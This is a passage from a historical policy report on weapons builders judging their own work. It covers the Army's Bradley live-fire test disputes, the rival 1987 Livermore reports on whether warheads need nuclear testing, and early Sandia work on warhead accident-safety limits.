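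The testers can correct this if they know how often rounds hit the ammunition and what happens when they do. Adding those hits back in gives 3.1 again. The laboratory's approach can produce a fair estimate, but only if someone does this calculation with good figures and reports the result. Burton's approach avoids the calculation but needs many vehicles. With only ten random shots, there is about an 11 percent chance (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times) that none hits the ammunition, and the test would then be as misleading as the planned one.

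Critics also objected that records of past hits leave out vehicles that nobody recovered, and that those hits may not resemble the ones in the next war. GAO thought that Burton's side had generally answered these points. It concluded that only some form of random selection could avoid even the appearance of bias, but that simple random selection wasted targets, which could cost as much as $3 million each. As a stopgap, it suggested choosing some shots randomly and others deliberately. It thought a lasting solution required the two sides to decide first what the tests were for.

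### Ten shots at a loaded vehicle

In the first phase of testing, in 1985, the Army fired 68 shots, but only ten at a fully loaded Bradley. The other 58 were at vehicles and components in various configurations. These figures come from testimony by General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, in *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023), an anonymous online copy of an account of a congressional hearing.

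According to GAO, when the Army's testers fired at loaded vehicles, they aimed all ten shots to miss the ammunition because they felt they already knew what hitting it would do. They also used the cavalry version, which had a smaller crew, rather than the version in which one hit could injure the most people.

Some first-phase shots did hit ammunition, presumably among the other 58. They showed that direct hits on explosives or propellant were the greatest threat to the crew, as expected, but also that some of these hits were survivable, which earlier tests had not revealed. The survivable hits favored the Bradley, but they undercut the laboratory's reason for avoiding the ammunition in the loaded shots, because its engineers had known less about such hits than they thought. The automatic fire extinguisher also behaved unexpectedly, releasing its halon gas when there was no fire on 45 percent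 of the shots into the space it protected.

The tests also exposed gaps in the laboratory's computer description of the Bradley. One shot cut a wire missing from the model and immobilized the turret. The laboratory still considered its predictions acceptably close to the results. Burton counted a prediction as reasonable if it came within 30 percentage points of the assessed damage, and found that about half of 18 shots at the Bradley and a comparison vehicle met this standard. GAO considered his cutoff arbitrary, though perhaps reasonable, and the number of shots too small to settle the matter.

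It criticized more strongly a statement in the Army's report to Congress that predictions and results agreed fairly well on average. If a model predicts that five of ten shots will destroy the vehicle, and the other five do instead, the average is exactly right even though the model is wrong about every shot. But anyone deciding where to add armor needs to know which shots are dangerous.

The laboratory then changed the model to give a range of possible outcomes for each shot. GAO accepted that the results of real shots vary widely, but pointed out that a single result could now rarely prove the model wrong.

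GAO's first assessment, *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986), concluded that the first phase of tests did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, and that the Army had set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable. The Army's report also left out the casualties and total losses to expect when a missile or shell hit the vehicle. The Defense Department official who monitored the tests had reported that most antitank weapons did considerable damage and that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas.

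But GAO did not adopt Burton's view of the models. It said a proper assessment still needed critical data from them. The invented example shows why this is reasonable. After ten shots aimed to miss the ammunition, nobody could work out an overall casualty rate without some estimate for the hits the Army had avoided.

GAO later reported another flaw that favored the Bradley. The Army had compared it with a second vehicle, which GAO's public text does not name, and had loaded that vehicle with substitute munitions that may have exploded more violently than the real ones. Congress was not told of this. Even so, by GAO's account, earlier investigators had not concluded that anyone chose the shots to make the Bradley look safer.

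### The Army's answer

Burton and Thurman both testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee on January 28, 1986. According to *Hopeless Hardware*, a Los Angeles Times editorial about the hearing, Burton said there was "no program to shoot real Soviet weapons at U.S. vehicles" loaded as they would be in combat. His own program was supposed to do that, but it had fallen far behind and fired no shots at armored vehicles in fiscal 1986.

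Thurman replied that the Army had written the Bradley test plan jointly with the Defense Secretary's office, which had approved it, and that both that office and GAO had observed the tests. His reply is a good answer to any charge that the Army had hidden what it was doing, but a weaker one to criticism of the results, because GAO had watched the tests and still thought the conditions favored the vehicle. On hits that the Army expected to be catastrophic, Thurman said, "There is no need to test for that." GAO acknowledged that avoiding the ammunition did not necessarily conflict with the objectives the department had approved in January 1985.

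He also gave the example of shot 38, for which the Defense Department's analyst counted five casualties and the Army counted three, partly because they disagreed about whether a ruptured eardrum made a soldier a casualty. Thurman pointed to a general sitting beside him, who had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and gone on to win the Distinguished Service Cross in the same action. A paper from the Army's own laboratory argued, however, that the pain and hearing loss could leave a soldier unable to do some tasks. GAO found little research to support either position.

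Thurman's broader argument was that armor is only part of what keeps a crew alive. An analyst can write the chance that an enemy destroys a vehicle as a product:

chance of a kill = chance the enemy engages it × chance of a hit if engaged × chance of a kill if hit

In GAO's illustration, 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 gives 0.14. Live-fire tests measure only the last term. Speed, firepower and good use of terrain can reduce the first two terms, so the Army was right that a vulnerable vehicle might still be worth having. But it had little evidence about those terms either. GAO's second *Bradley Vehicle* report (November 1986) called it questionable whether the Bradley could carry infantry safely, because the Army had not demonstrated that the vehicle could use cover and concealment effectively.

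### The second phase and the ellipse

The Army began the second phase in March 1986. The Defense Secretary's office had told it to choose shots from combat data, and the Army had responded with a compromise:

1. Choose the most common directions of attack in past wars.
2. Draw an ellipse around the center of the vehicle as seen from each direction, sized to the spread of the weapon's hits on a test range.
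3. Let the test director pick any point inside the ellipse.

The Army reasoned that gunners aim at the center and that 68 percent of their shots would fall inside the ellipse. Burton found a statistical error. In a normal distribution, 68 percent of results fall within one standard deviation of the average only when they vary along one dimension. Shots vary both horizontally and vertically, so an ellipse of one standard deviation each way contains just 39 percent of them. In combat records for the RPG-7, a common Soviet antitank weapon, only 29 percent of hits fell inside the Army's ellipse.

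GAO thought the sample of shots was probably biased, though it saw no evidence that the Army had intended this. Shots would cluster in the middle of the vehicle, and there was already controversy about moving less vulnerable components there. The plan also didn't really use random selection, since the director still picked the points.

The Army's chief of staff suspended the tests in April. In May the Defense Department turned to outside experts, including the National Research Council's Board on Army Science and Technology. The board proposed choosing each shot's direction, range and point of impact at random, subject to three rules. Testers would drop shots that nearly duplicated others, keep only those whose paths crossed the crew compartment, and count a shot as a total loss without firing it if the result would obviously be catastrophic. The last rule addressed the laboratory's complaint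 about wasting vehicles while keeping such shots in the results.

Testing resumed in October under a six-volume plan that listed the shots and the predicted result of each. The testers now needed the department's approval to depart from the plan. GAO called it the most detailed live-fire plan it had seen, but objected to how it compared the standard Bradley with a better-protected version. The Army planned to fire 12 matched pairs of shots and count how often each version did better. By the usual 5 percent significance standard, one version would have to do better in at least 10 pairs, so the test could easily miss a real improvement. Four of the pairs also reused first-phase shots that the laboratory had chosen by judgment.

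GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the plan still included too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons for a statistically significant result. It also found that the separate operational tests, which examined how troops would fight with the vehicle, did not include helicopters or mainly armored opponents. The Army later added information on tank-heavy battles to its evaluation, as GAO had recommended. The Defense Department's final report combined the live-fire results with the models and covered both versions of the Bradley, as GAO had asked in February 1986.

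Burton was no longer in charge. In March 1987 Senator David Pryor and Representative Mel Levine said that the Air Force had forced him to retire for criticizing the tests, according to *The Nation* (1987), a Los Angeles Times news brief. The Pentagon's inspector general had cleared the Air Force of impropriety in a report that the two men called incomplete and misleading. The inspector general was judging his own department, but Levine was not neutral either. In August 1986 the House had rejected his amendment to stop Bradley purchases until Congress had the live-fire results, by 277 votes to 123, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 732*. The two accounts, as reported, do not settle why Burton left. GAO observed that replacing him seemed to have ended the mistrust between his office and the Army's testers, but that the armor tests remained far behind the aircraft tests.

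### Changes to the vehicle

The Army tested two modified Bradleys in the second phase. One had extra steel plates, a liner to catch metal fragments, and reactive armor, which explodes outward when a weapon hits it and weakens the blow. Its ammunition was stored in less exposed places inside. The other, a more radical design, had its fuel tanks and missiles on the outside and its cannon shells in separate compartments.

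Gebicke told Congress in December 1987 that the Army had chosen something close to the first. It planned to build the changes into about 3,200 future Bradleys and refit many of the older ones, at a cost of $1.6 billion over the vehicles' lifetime. Each vehicle's weight would rise from 50,000 to 65,000 pounds. That was 5,000 pounds more than the version the Army had tested, because it had decided on heavier plates. It had not yet checked whether the new version could still swim across a river.

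These changes were expensive, which suggests that the Army took the findings seriously once it had them and did not only want to protect its program. The tests were cheap by comparison. GAO estimated that even if their cost continued to grow, it would stay below half of one percent of the price of the Bradley fleet.

### The live-fire law and the Pentagon's test office

In late 1986 Congress made such tests compulsory for major new weapons. As GAO describes the law, a vehicle or aircraft may not go beyond low-rate production, the small first batches, until it has undergone realistic survivability testing. In a realistic test, testers fire the weapons it is likely to face in combat at it while it carries its normal load of fuel and explosives, and they give the most weight to possible casualties. The program must pay for the tests and do them early enough to fix any problems they reveal. The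 defense secretary can waive full testing by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

The law gave Burton the loaded vehicles he had wanted but did not specify how to choose the aim points. Test officials also warned GAO that a design is usually too fixed for major changes by the time of low-rate production, and they recommended testing components earlier. The law left the tests with the armed services, although an April 1986 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, *The Bradley vehicle's troubles*, had argued that tests by the service that wants a weapon lack credibility.

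In 1983, Congress had already created an office that could supply some independence, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee tests of how weapons perform in the hands of troops. The Senate approved it by 91 votes to 5, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*. POGO points out that DOT&E did not find the problems with the Bradley tests. A different part of the Pentagon handled live-fire testing at first.

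DOT&E later took over live-fire oversight as well. In 2019 the Army was still conducting the tests, now on an upgraded Bradley, and DOT&E reported that early analysis of the first phase had revealed no significant or unexpected vulnerabilities. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The live-fire law stayed in force, but far fewer people were left to check the services' tests.

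## Two Livermore reports on whether warheads need nuclear tests, 1987 to the present

The Army had avoided the most destructive shots at its own vehicle, but in the same years the builders of nuclear warheads wanted to keep testing. Livermore and Los Alamos exploded warheads under the Nevada desert, and members of Congress who favored a test ban asked whether the tests were necessary. Livermore had gained from optimism about the X-ray laser, but in this debate both laboratories stood to gain from doubts about their own warheads, because a warhead that might fail was a reason to keep testing.

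A 1963 treaty had moved American and Soviet tests underground, and a treaty signed in 1974 limited them to 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed a much lower limit, with unlimited tests below 1 kiloton at a special site and about one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile's reliability. A comprehensive ban would remove the reliability tests that even this proposal kept, and Reagan administration officials argued that this was a reason not to negotiate one.

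### A request for one physicist

On March 30, 1987, Senator Edward Kennedy and five members of the House wrote to Livermore's director, Roger Batzel. They wanted Ray Kidder, a theoretical physicist at the laboratory, to answer two questions. The first was whether past problems with warheads showed that nuclear explosions were needed to find or correct faults. The second was whether it would be enough to inspect the warheads, test them without nuclear explosions, and rebuild them to their original specifications.

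The members had a good idea of what Kidder would tell them. He had already criticized a 1983 report by Jack Rosengren, of the contractor R&D Associates, who argued that a test ban would badly weaken the country's ability to keep its warheads reliable. He had also reviewed a classified paper on the subject that Batzel had given Congress. In a further reply to Rosengren, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, Kidder argued that none of Rosengren's examples showed a need for testing.

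Batzel answered on April 17 that the request was unusual but he would honor it. Kidder could see the technical material and send Congress his findings, classified and unclassified, whenever he finished. But Batzel added that Kidder had no recent experience as a weapons designer and had never been responsible for judging warheads in the stockpile, so he had asked George Miller, who ran the weapons program, for a separate analysis. Marsh (1993), in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, writes that Livermore agreed to Kidder's report only on condition that it could submit a second one. Batzel's letter contains no such condition.

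Kidder was treated much better than Roy Woodruff had been two years earlier, when Batzel discouraged Woodruff from sending corrections of Edward Teller's claims. This was probably in part because members of Congress had asked for Kidder in writing. Each side had also picked an author whose conclusion it could predict. Livermore issued both reports in October 1987.

### The two answers

Miller wrote the management report, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987), with Paul Brown, the arms control chief, and Carol Alonso, a deputy division leader. Kidder's report was *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987). Parts of it are still secret, but Greg Mello's *No Serious Problems* (1995), written for a citizens' group that opposed the laboratories' plans, quotes the public version at length.

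Most American warheads explode in two stages. In the primary, the first stage, ordinary high explosive squeezes a core of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts, and a little fusion fuel boosts that reaction. The energy of the primary then ignites the second stage, called the secondary. If the boosting falls short, the secondary may not ignite, and the warhead then produces only a small part of its intended yield (the energy it releases).

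| Question | Miller, Brown and Alonso | Kidder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do past faults show a need for nuclear tests? | Yes. A third of the designs since 1958 needed them after deployment | No. The 14 cases that people usually cite say little about the stockpile of 1987 |
| Does success in predicting yields show that warheads are reliable? | No. Designers leave wide margins in a first test and trim them later | Yes. Predictions would often fail if small differences in manufacture mattered |
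| Can the plants rebuild warheads without a nuclear test? | Probably, but only while test-experienced staff remain | Yes, if they use the original materials |
| Must the people responsible have experience of nuclear tests? | Yes | Eventually not |
| What should the government do? | Accept no further limits yet, and test more to prepare for any | Fund a program to get ready for a ban |

Miller and his colleagues noted that a warhead usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few to cover every temperature, age and type of handling. Designers filled the gaps with judgment they had learned from tests. Most problems in the stockpile had not needed a nuclear test to fix, but management believed this was only because experienced people had decided which ones did. Miller and his colleagues argued that without tests those people would retire or leave, and their skill could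 decay in as little as three to five years.

The managers attributed that figure to 1985 testimony to Congress by officials of both design laboratories. Livermore's witness was Woodruff, who had shown that he would contradict his own laboratory's enthusiasts, so there is good reason to think the worry was sincere. But the evidence for it was thin, because it came from the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which lasted about three years. Anything beyond the third year was a projection.

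Kidder first considered the 14 designs. Nine dated from the 1960s, and he blamed their problems on the rush to build weapons during the moratorium, when nobody could test them. The other five had problems in the 1980s, and he thought the laboratories had not tested these adequately either. Two differed from the tested prototypes, two had never been tested after exposure to the cold, shock and handling that a weapon undergoes on its way to a target, and one contained a changed explosive.

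Kidder's most direct evidence was the record of predicted and actual yields. In the decade to 1986, all but one of the new primaries performed satisfactorily the first time the laboratories fired them. The exception had a more complicated design, failed again after a redesign, and never entered the stockpile. Kidder argued that a test device always differs a little from the one in the calculations, so designs that kept matching their predictions had to tolerate small differences. He argued that a rebuilt warhead would contain differences of the same kind.

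### What the one-third figure counts

The arithmetic behind the managers' best-known number is correct. They listed 15 of the 41 designs that the two laboratories had put into the stockpile since 1958. One of the 15 was a warhead they could not name, so they named as many designs as Kidder did. In April 1987, Owens had already given a similar proportion for designs with reliability problems in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation.

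However, the list includes several kinds of problems. Seven of the 15 designs had the same fault, an unexpected sensitivity to the radioactive aging of a component, which the laboratories had understood and solved long before 1987. Livermore knowingly deployed the W79 artillery shell with less capability than the Army wanted and later needed a test to certify an improvement, so this wasn't a reliability failure. The table of "post-deployment" tests includes the W80 cruise missile warhead, but the W80 failed a test just before deployment.

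This weakens the figure but does not remove the worry, because a single misunderstanding had affected seven types of weapon at once. The managers pointed out that modern designs also shared explosives, detonators and other parts.

They reported that in three quarters of the troubled designs, only nuclear testing had revealed the problem. For the W80, Los Alamos had tried the primary at low temperature without a nuclear explosion and seen nothing wrong. In the nuclear test, the cold primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the secondary. Los Alamos changed the design, and it passed a second cold test. Kidder could fairly answer that a cold test belonged in the development program and that the laboratories now knew to do one. But his record of accurate predictions for new primaries doesn't cover this danger well, because designers usually ran the first test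 of a device with generous margins and under easier conditions.

### Two warheads, read both ways

The rebuilding of the W68, Livermore's warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, was the closest thing to a trial of what Kidder had in mind. Routine inspection showed that the warhead's high explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had already tried in a nuclear test during development. It also had to change other materials because some suppliers had gone out of business. Livermore then detonated a rebuilt warhead under simulated extreme conditions. The yield was acceptable but lower than the designers had predicted, and they never found out why.

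Miller and his colleagues took this as proof that rebuilt warheads need tests, because experienced designers had judged each change harmless and something had made a difference anyway. When the Navy asked to relax the warhead's costly maintenance, Livermore advised against it, in large part because of the test result. The managers thought that even a fresh batch of the original explosive might have caused the same loss.

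Kidder drew the opposite conclusion from the case. Inspectors had found the fault without a nuclear explosion, and in his view the laboratory could have corrected it without one. By his count, the W68 was the only weapon in the stockpile's history to develop a reliability problem after more than four years in service. Its unstable explosive was no longer in use.

The managers and Kidder disagreed little about what happened. The managers treated an unexplained shortfall in yield as a warning, while Kidder counted the test as a pass because the yield was acceptable. The managers had the better argument on one point, since nobody could know that the yield was acceptable until the test. But Livermore had changed the warhead rather than copied it, so the result is little evidence of how an exact copy would perform.

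The W52, a Los Alamos warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, is a more worrying case for both sides. In 1959 two accidents with its type of high explosive killed six people at the laboratory. Los Alamos switched to a safer explosive during the moratorium, relying on calculations and nonnuclear experiments. The designers were so confident in the new version that they did not test it as soon as testing resumed in 1961, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they did test it, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. Within three months they redesigned it and tested it successfully.

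The managers thought this showed that calculations cannot replace nuclear tests. Kidder classed the W52 as having entered the stockpile without adequate testing. Both descriptions are true, but the people who trusted the untested redesign were veterans of nuclear testing, only a few years into a pause in tests, and the managers wanted to preserve the judgment of such people. The safest lesson is a narrower one that both reports support, which is to avoid changing the explosive in a warhead that nobody can test.

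### What counts as adequately tested

Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "thoroughly tested" meant. Kidder defended a stockpile of such weapons, and Miller and his colleagues replied that none existed.

Under Kidder's standard, any warhead that failed could be called inadequately tested, so no failure would ever count against him. He partly avoided this problem by naming specific omissions, such as never firing a unit from the production line, which someone with access could look up for each design. He also proposed that the laboratories identify and correct any inadequately tested weapons still in the stockpile. But according to Mello, government censors cut the word in Kidder's report indicating how much of the current stockpile had passed such tests. Mello inferred that most or all of it had, but outsiders could not check this, and Kidder's definition depended on it.

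The managers' standard has the opposite problem. If no warhead is ever thoroughly tested, no amount of testing could make a ban acceptable. Testing had never given them statistical assurance either, and both camps had always relied on physics and judgment. A warhead design that fails one time in ten, for example, has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of passing ten tests in a row.

They also disagreed about how large a shortfall in yield counts as a failure. The radius of a given level of blast shrinks only with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead at half its intended yield still has about 79 percent of the intended blast radius. That reduction would make little difference in an attack on a city, but it could matter to a planner targeting a buried missile silo. The cube-root relationship also isn't reassuring about a failure like the W80's.

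Whether the plants could make a close enough copy of a warhead was a factual question. The managers had a good example, from outside their own field, of how a copy can fall short. In 1982 the Navy hired Lockheed, on Britain's behalf, to rebuild rocket motors for Polaris missiles that had long been out of production. The original insulation for the motor chamber was no longer available. A replacement met every specification but wore away much faster in a full-scale firing, so the engineers had to make it thicker. Livermore had seen something similar in its W84 cruise missile warhead. A deployed unit produced a lower yield than the warhead had in its last development test, and none of the known changes could explain the loss.

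These cases are strong evidence that a written specification leaves things out, but weaker evidence that the government could not prepare for a test ban. Kidder's report mainly recommended preparing, and called for a Readiness Program that would, among other things, secure the materials for rebuilding existing designs before a ban took effect.

The managers wanted to prepare by testing more first, under something like a 1980 plan that would have raised the number of nuclear tests by half for two years and then by a further quarter. That plan had received only part of its funding, and by the managers' own account, research on nuclear-driven weapons such as the X-ray laser had since taken up most of Livermore's additional testing resources. The government had earmarked much of that money, so the choice wasn't entirely the laboratory's. Still, this use of the money is hard to reconcile with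 the claim that the stockpile's reliability depended on more tests.

### Judgment that comes from testing

The managers' position may have reflected the laboratory's culture as well as its budget. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), based on fieldwork among Livermore's weapons scientists in the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson compared nuclear tests to rites of initiation. Young designers worked for a long time on calculations that senior colleagues could criticize, then risked their reputation on a test. Designers who had been through more tests had more authority in later arguments, and repeated success made the whole community feel that it had the weapons under control.

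On this account, designers could sincerely believe that a test ban would destroy their knowledge, because they had learned from tests whose knowledge to trust. The management report closely matches this account. Miller and his colleagues described younger designers taking their computer results to "test-seasoned" seniors for confirmation, and said that relying on scientists who had never tested a weapon was a "script for failure".

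Gusterson's explanation also makes sense of Batzel's letter. Batzel objected that Kidder lacked recent design experience, but Congress wanted to know, among other things, whether such experience was indispensable. A laboratory that accepts only experienced designers as judges of that question has already assumed part of the answer.

Experienced weapons scientists disagreed in any case. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years, told Mello that the reliability argument against a moratorium was "utter rubbish." Kidder appended supportive statements from Hans Bethe and Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos. These men had as much standing as anyone at Livermore and no longer had a program to protect. Mark also pointed out that nobody had tested a nuclear weapon before 1945, yet the first bomb took only two or three years. This was one of his weaker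 points, because the people who built it were free to test their work.

The University of California asked its scientific advisory committee to study the question that year. The committee spent many days with the designers and agreed that confidence "could not have been maintained undiminished without nuclear testing." It also rejected a charge that the laboratories had deliberately designed warheads to need further tests. The managers called the study independent, but the committee was advising the university, which ran the laboratories under contract. Members of the university's physics faculty at Santa Barbara published a response.

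### From the reports to the moratorium

Congress adopted Kidder's Readiness Program in the defense act for fiscal 1989, according to Marsh. The act required the Energy Department to keep up inspections and nonnuclear testing, and to make sure it had the materials, processes and people to rebuild existing warheads.

Congress then asked the department whether it could rebuild warheads without nuclear tests. Congress did not specify exact copies, and the department assumed that it would add modern safety features where a design needed them. In December 1990 it reported that it could probably rebuild most weapons but would need a nuclear test to certify any of them, with or without upgrades. Marsh explains that "certify" meant stating the yield within a small range. That is a harder requirement than being confident that the warhead will work, so the answer again depended heavily on a definition,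 this time of "certify".

In 1992 Congress stopped nuclear testing for nine months, starting at the end of September. After that, the law allowed up to 15 tests through September 1996, mostly to add safety features, and let the president ask for an occasional reliability test. Mello reported that by early 1995 nobody had requested one. President Clinton extended the moratorium and in September 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, but the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since September 1992.

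The laboratories changed their position quickly. According to Mello, their managers agreed by 1995 that the country could maintain its deterrent without testing. Los Alamos was preparing to make new plutonium cores, although only a few years earlier its management had supported the argument that rebuilding was unreliable.

### The record without testing

Most of the managers' three to five years had passed by 1997. They had forecast that the laboratories would no longer be able to deal with stockpile problems about as well as before, and the later reviews don't support this. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) described "major successes" over the previous decade in finding and resolving significant problems, and concluded that it was possible to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. One fear about aging also receded as government studies put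 the minimum life of the plutonium cores first at 45 to 60 years and later at about a century.

In 2002 the National Academies reported that during the last decade of testing, the laboratories had tested about one stockpile system a year, and all but two of these tests used newly produced units. When results differed from predictions, the cause was a difference in final design or manufacture, never aging. Ending the tests therefore removed much less of a check on old warheads than the public debate implied, which supports Kidder. *Senate Hearing 105-267*, from 1997, includes a statement of the common belief that periodic testing had kept the stockpile safe and reliable for most of 52 years. But the surprises came from manufacturing, and any rebuilding program has to manufacture again, as the managers argued.

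They were right about lost manufacturing knowledge in at least one case. When the government refurbished the W76 submarine warhead in the 2000s, it had trouble remaking a classified material known as Fogbank, which caused a delay of about a year. GAO reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The government eventually made the material without a nuclear test. The National Research Council also found notable problems in maintaining staff and facilities, alongside the technical successes.

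None of this shows that Kidder's own plan would have been enough, because the government built a far larger program. That program, called stockpile stewardship, included new supercomputers, X-ray machines for filming mock implosions, and a giant fusion laser. Miller and his colleagues had asked for such tools in 1987, while warning that the tools could only slow the loss of skill. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group that opposed the program, put the program's annual cost at $6 billion including waste management, compared with a Cold War average of $3.7 billion, adjusted for inflation.

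Kidder wrote in *Nature* in April 1997 that the government's plans had serious flaws and that rebuilding proven weapons when necessary had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*. He may have been right that a cheaper program would have worked, but nobody tried it.

An uneventful record is also weaker evidence with warheads than with aircraft or reactors. If nuclear tests were once the only way to find three quarters of the serious faults, some faults could now go unnoticed, and the record since testing stopped in 1992 would look the same. The main counterargument is that most of the old faults were in new or recently changed designs, while the government has since kept designs that had been tested. That makes a hidden failure less likely, but the argument weakens each time a refurbishment replaces parts.

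Most of the assurance that the warheads work still comes from the people who design them. The laboratory directors assess the stockpile every year, and the National Academies' reviewers relied heavily on what designers told them in classified briefings. The laboratories' interest has partly reversed since 1987. Doubts about untested warheads once supported their testing budget. Now their largest program depends on the belief that they can judge warheads without nuclear tests, though some doubt still helps them justify new equipment. This change in incentives doesn't make the current assessments wrong, but people without a clearance have few ways to check them.

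On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He gave other countries' testing programs as his reason and did not cite a fault in an American warhead, the problem that Miller and his colleagues had expected a test ban to leave unsolved. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a secret explosive test in 2020, which China denied.

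## Nuclear warhead safety and review between rival laboratories, 1968 to the present

The 1987 reports dealt with whether a warhead would explode when the president ordered it to. Some engineers at Sandia were more worried about a warhead exploding by accident in a plane crash or fire. Warhead safety is the strongest case in this report for letting builders assess their own work. People inside the laboratories found the danger and pressed the government for sixteen years to deal with it, and the laboratories later accepted regular checks by a rival.

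### The limits of 1968

Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. After Thule, Sandia set up its first nuclear weapon safety department. William Stevens ran it and later wrote an internal history of the subject, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001).

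Stevens found the existing requirement hard to interpret. It typically limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could carry a risk of about one in 100.

In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's liaison committee with the AEC, issued limits with units attached. They appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990):

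| Situation | Highest allowed chance of a nuclear detonation | Counted per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion | Warhead, over its lifetime |
| Accident, such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million | Warhead, in each accident |
| Ordinary explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in a million, for a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | Such event |

The first two limits apply before anyone sends the signal that prepares the warhead for use. For a stockpile of 20,000 warheads, the first allows about one chance in 50,000 of an accidental detonation over all their lifetimes. For a crash with four bombs aboard, as at Thule, the second allows one chance in 250,000. The last limit, called one-point safety, covers a blow or fire that sets off the ordinary explosive at a single spot. The basic design has to meet this limit without relying on a separate safety device.

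Walske set no limit for scattered plutonium, and in 1990 the government was still studying whether it could set one. Plutonium can contaminate roughly 100 square kilometers if the conventional explosive in a typical warhead detonates, compared with about one square kilometer if the warhead only burns.

As with reactor accidents, engineers cannot confirm such small probabilities from experience. They would need about three million accidents without a detonation to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one in an accident is below one in a million. Stevens's colleagues therefore burned and crushed weapon parts to learn how they failed, and looked for devices that would fail predictably. Their electrical safety system of 1972 used two independent barriers to accidental arming, each of which should fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. Both should therefore fail in fewer than one accident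 in a million, unless they share a weakness, as two reactor pumps on the same power cable would.

### Who could change a weapon already in service

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute preview* (2019), he managed weapon design and development there for 39 years. No new weapon could enter the stockpile until he approved its release, and he refused to approve any without the new devices. The first bombs with these devices entered service in 1977. But he had no such control over the thousands of older weapons the armed services already held.

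Peurifoy first met resistance within his own laboratory, Sandia. In February 1974 he and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, proposed to Sandia's management that the government retrofit or retire the older weapons. Some managers objected that this would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that a retrofit would take money from research. Fowler warned the AEC about the older weapons in a letter that fall. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who was now the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons, reportedly replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe. Who do you guys think you are?"

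Cotter had a point about whose stockpile it was. The AEC and its successors designed, built and paid for warheads, but the services had custody of them and the defense secretary approved the rules for handling them. Both sides were supposed to judge safety, an arrangement officials called dual-agency responsibility. Stevens writes that an Army representative held up attempts to put this arrangement in writing, and that a 1978 draft agreement would have made the Energy Department subordinate on nuclear safety. Sandia's president objected strongly, and the Energy Department rewrote the draft. Stevens had prepared Sandia's replies, so his account gives only one side of the dispute.

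In 1977 Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel on Peurifoy's staff, worked out which weapons to retire, retrofit or replace, and in what order, within the factories' capacity. The Energy Department sent the proposal to the Defense Department in September 1978. By March 1979 the Defense Department had endorsed the proposal's goal in principle, but it preferred to replace weapons and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with producing new ones. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems, and wanted 17 left out. Only three retrofit programs went ahead. Work on one widely used bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

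The military had reasons for its reluctance. Retrofitting the two most common Air Force bombs would have cost about $360 million, by one White House estimate. Serious accidents had become rare after the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock in 1968. Safety devices could also fail. In the 1960s, one that Livermore added to a submarine warhead left the Navy with almost no confidence that the warheads would work, and it had to replace them all.

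Rivalry between the laboratories didn't always help either. When a Livermore bomb became far too expensive in 1977, Livermore blamed Sandia's safety system, although later reviews traced the cost to the weapon's many new technologies. Livermore then developed its own safety device, and a Livermore report reached a Sandia vice president in a blank envelope. Sandia's reviewers thought the first version was weak because a single event could bypass it. Livermore replaced it with a sounder approach, but the two laboratories argued for years about whose device to use.

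Sandia's engineers kept giving briefings. By mid-1985 they had given about 245, to some 2,200 people, most of whom worked at Sandia. The engineers worried most about a short-range missile called SRAM-A, which bombers carried on runway alert with their engines ready to start. In September 1980 a loaded B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that a different wind could have led to something worse than Chernobyl.

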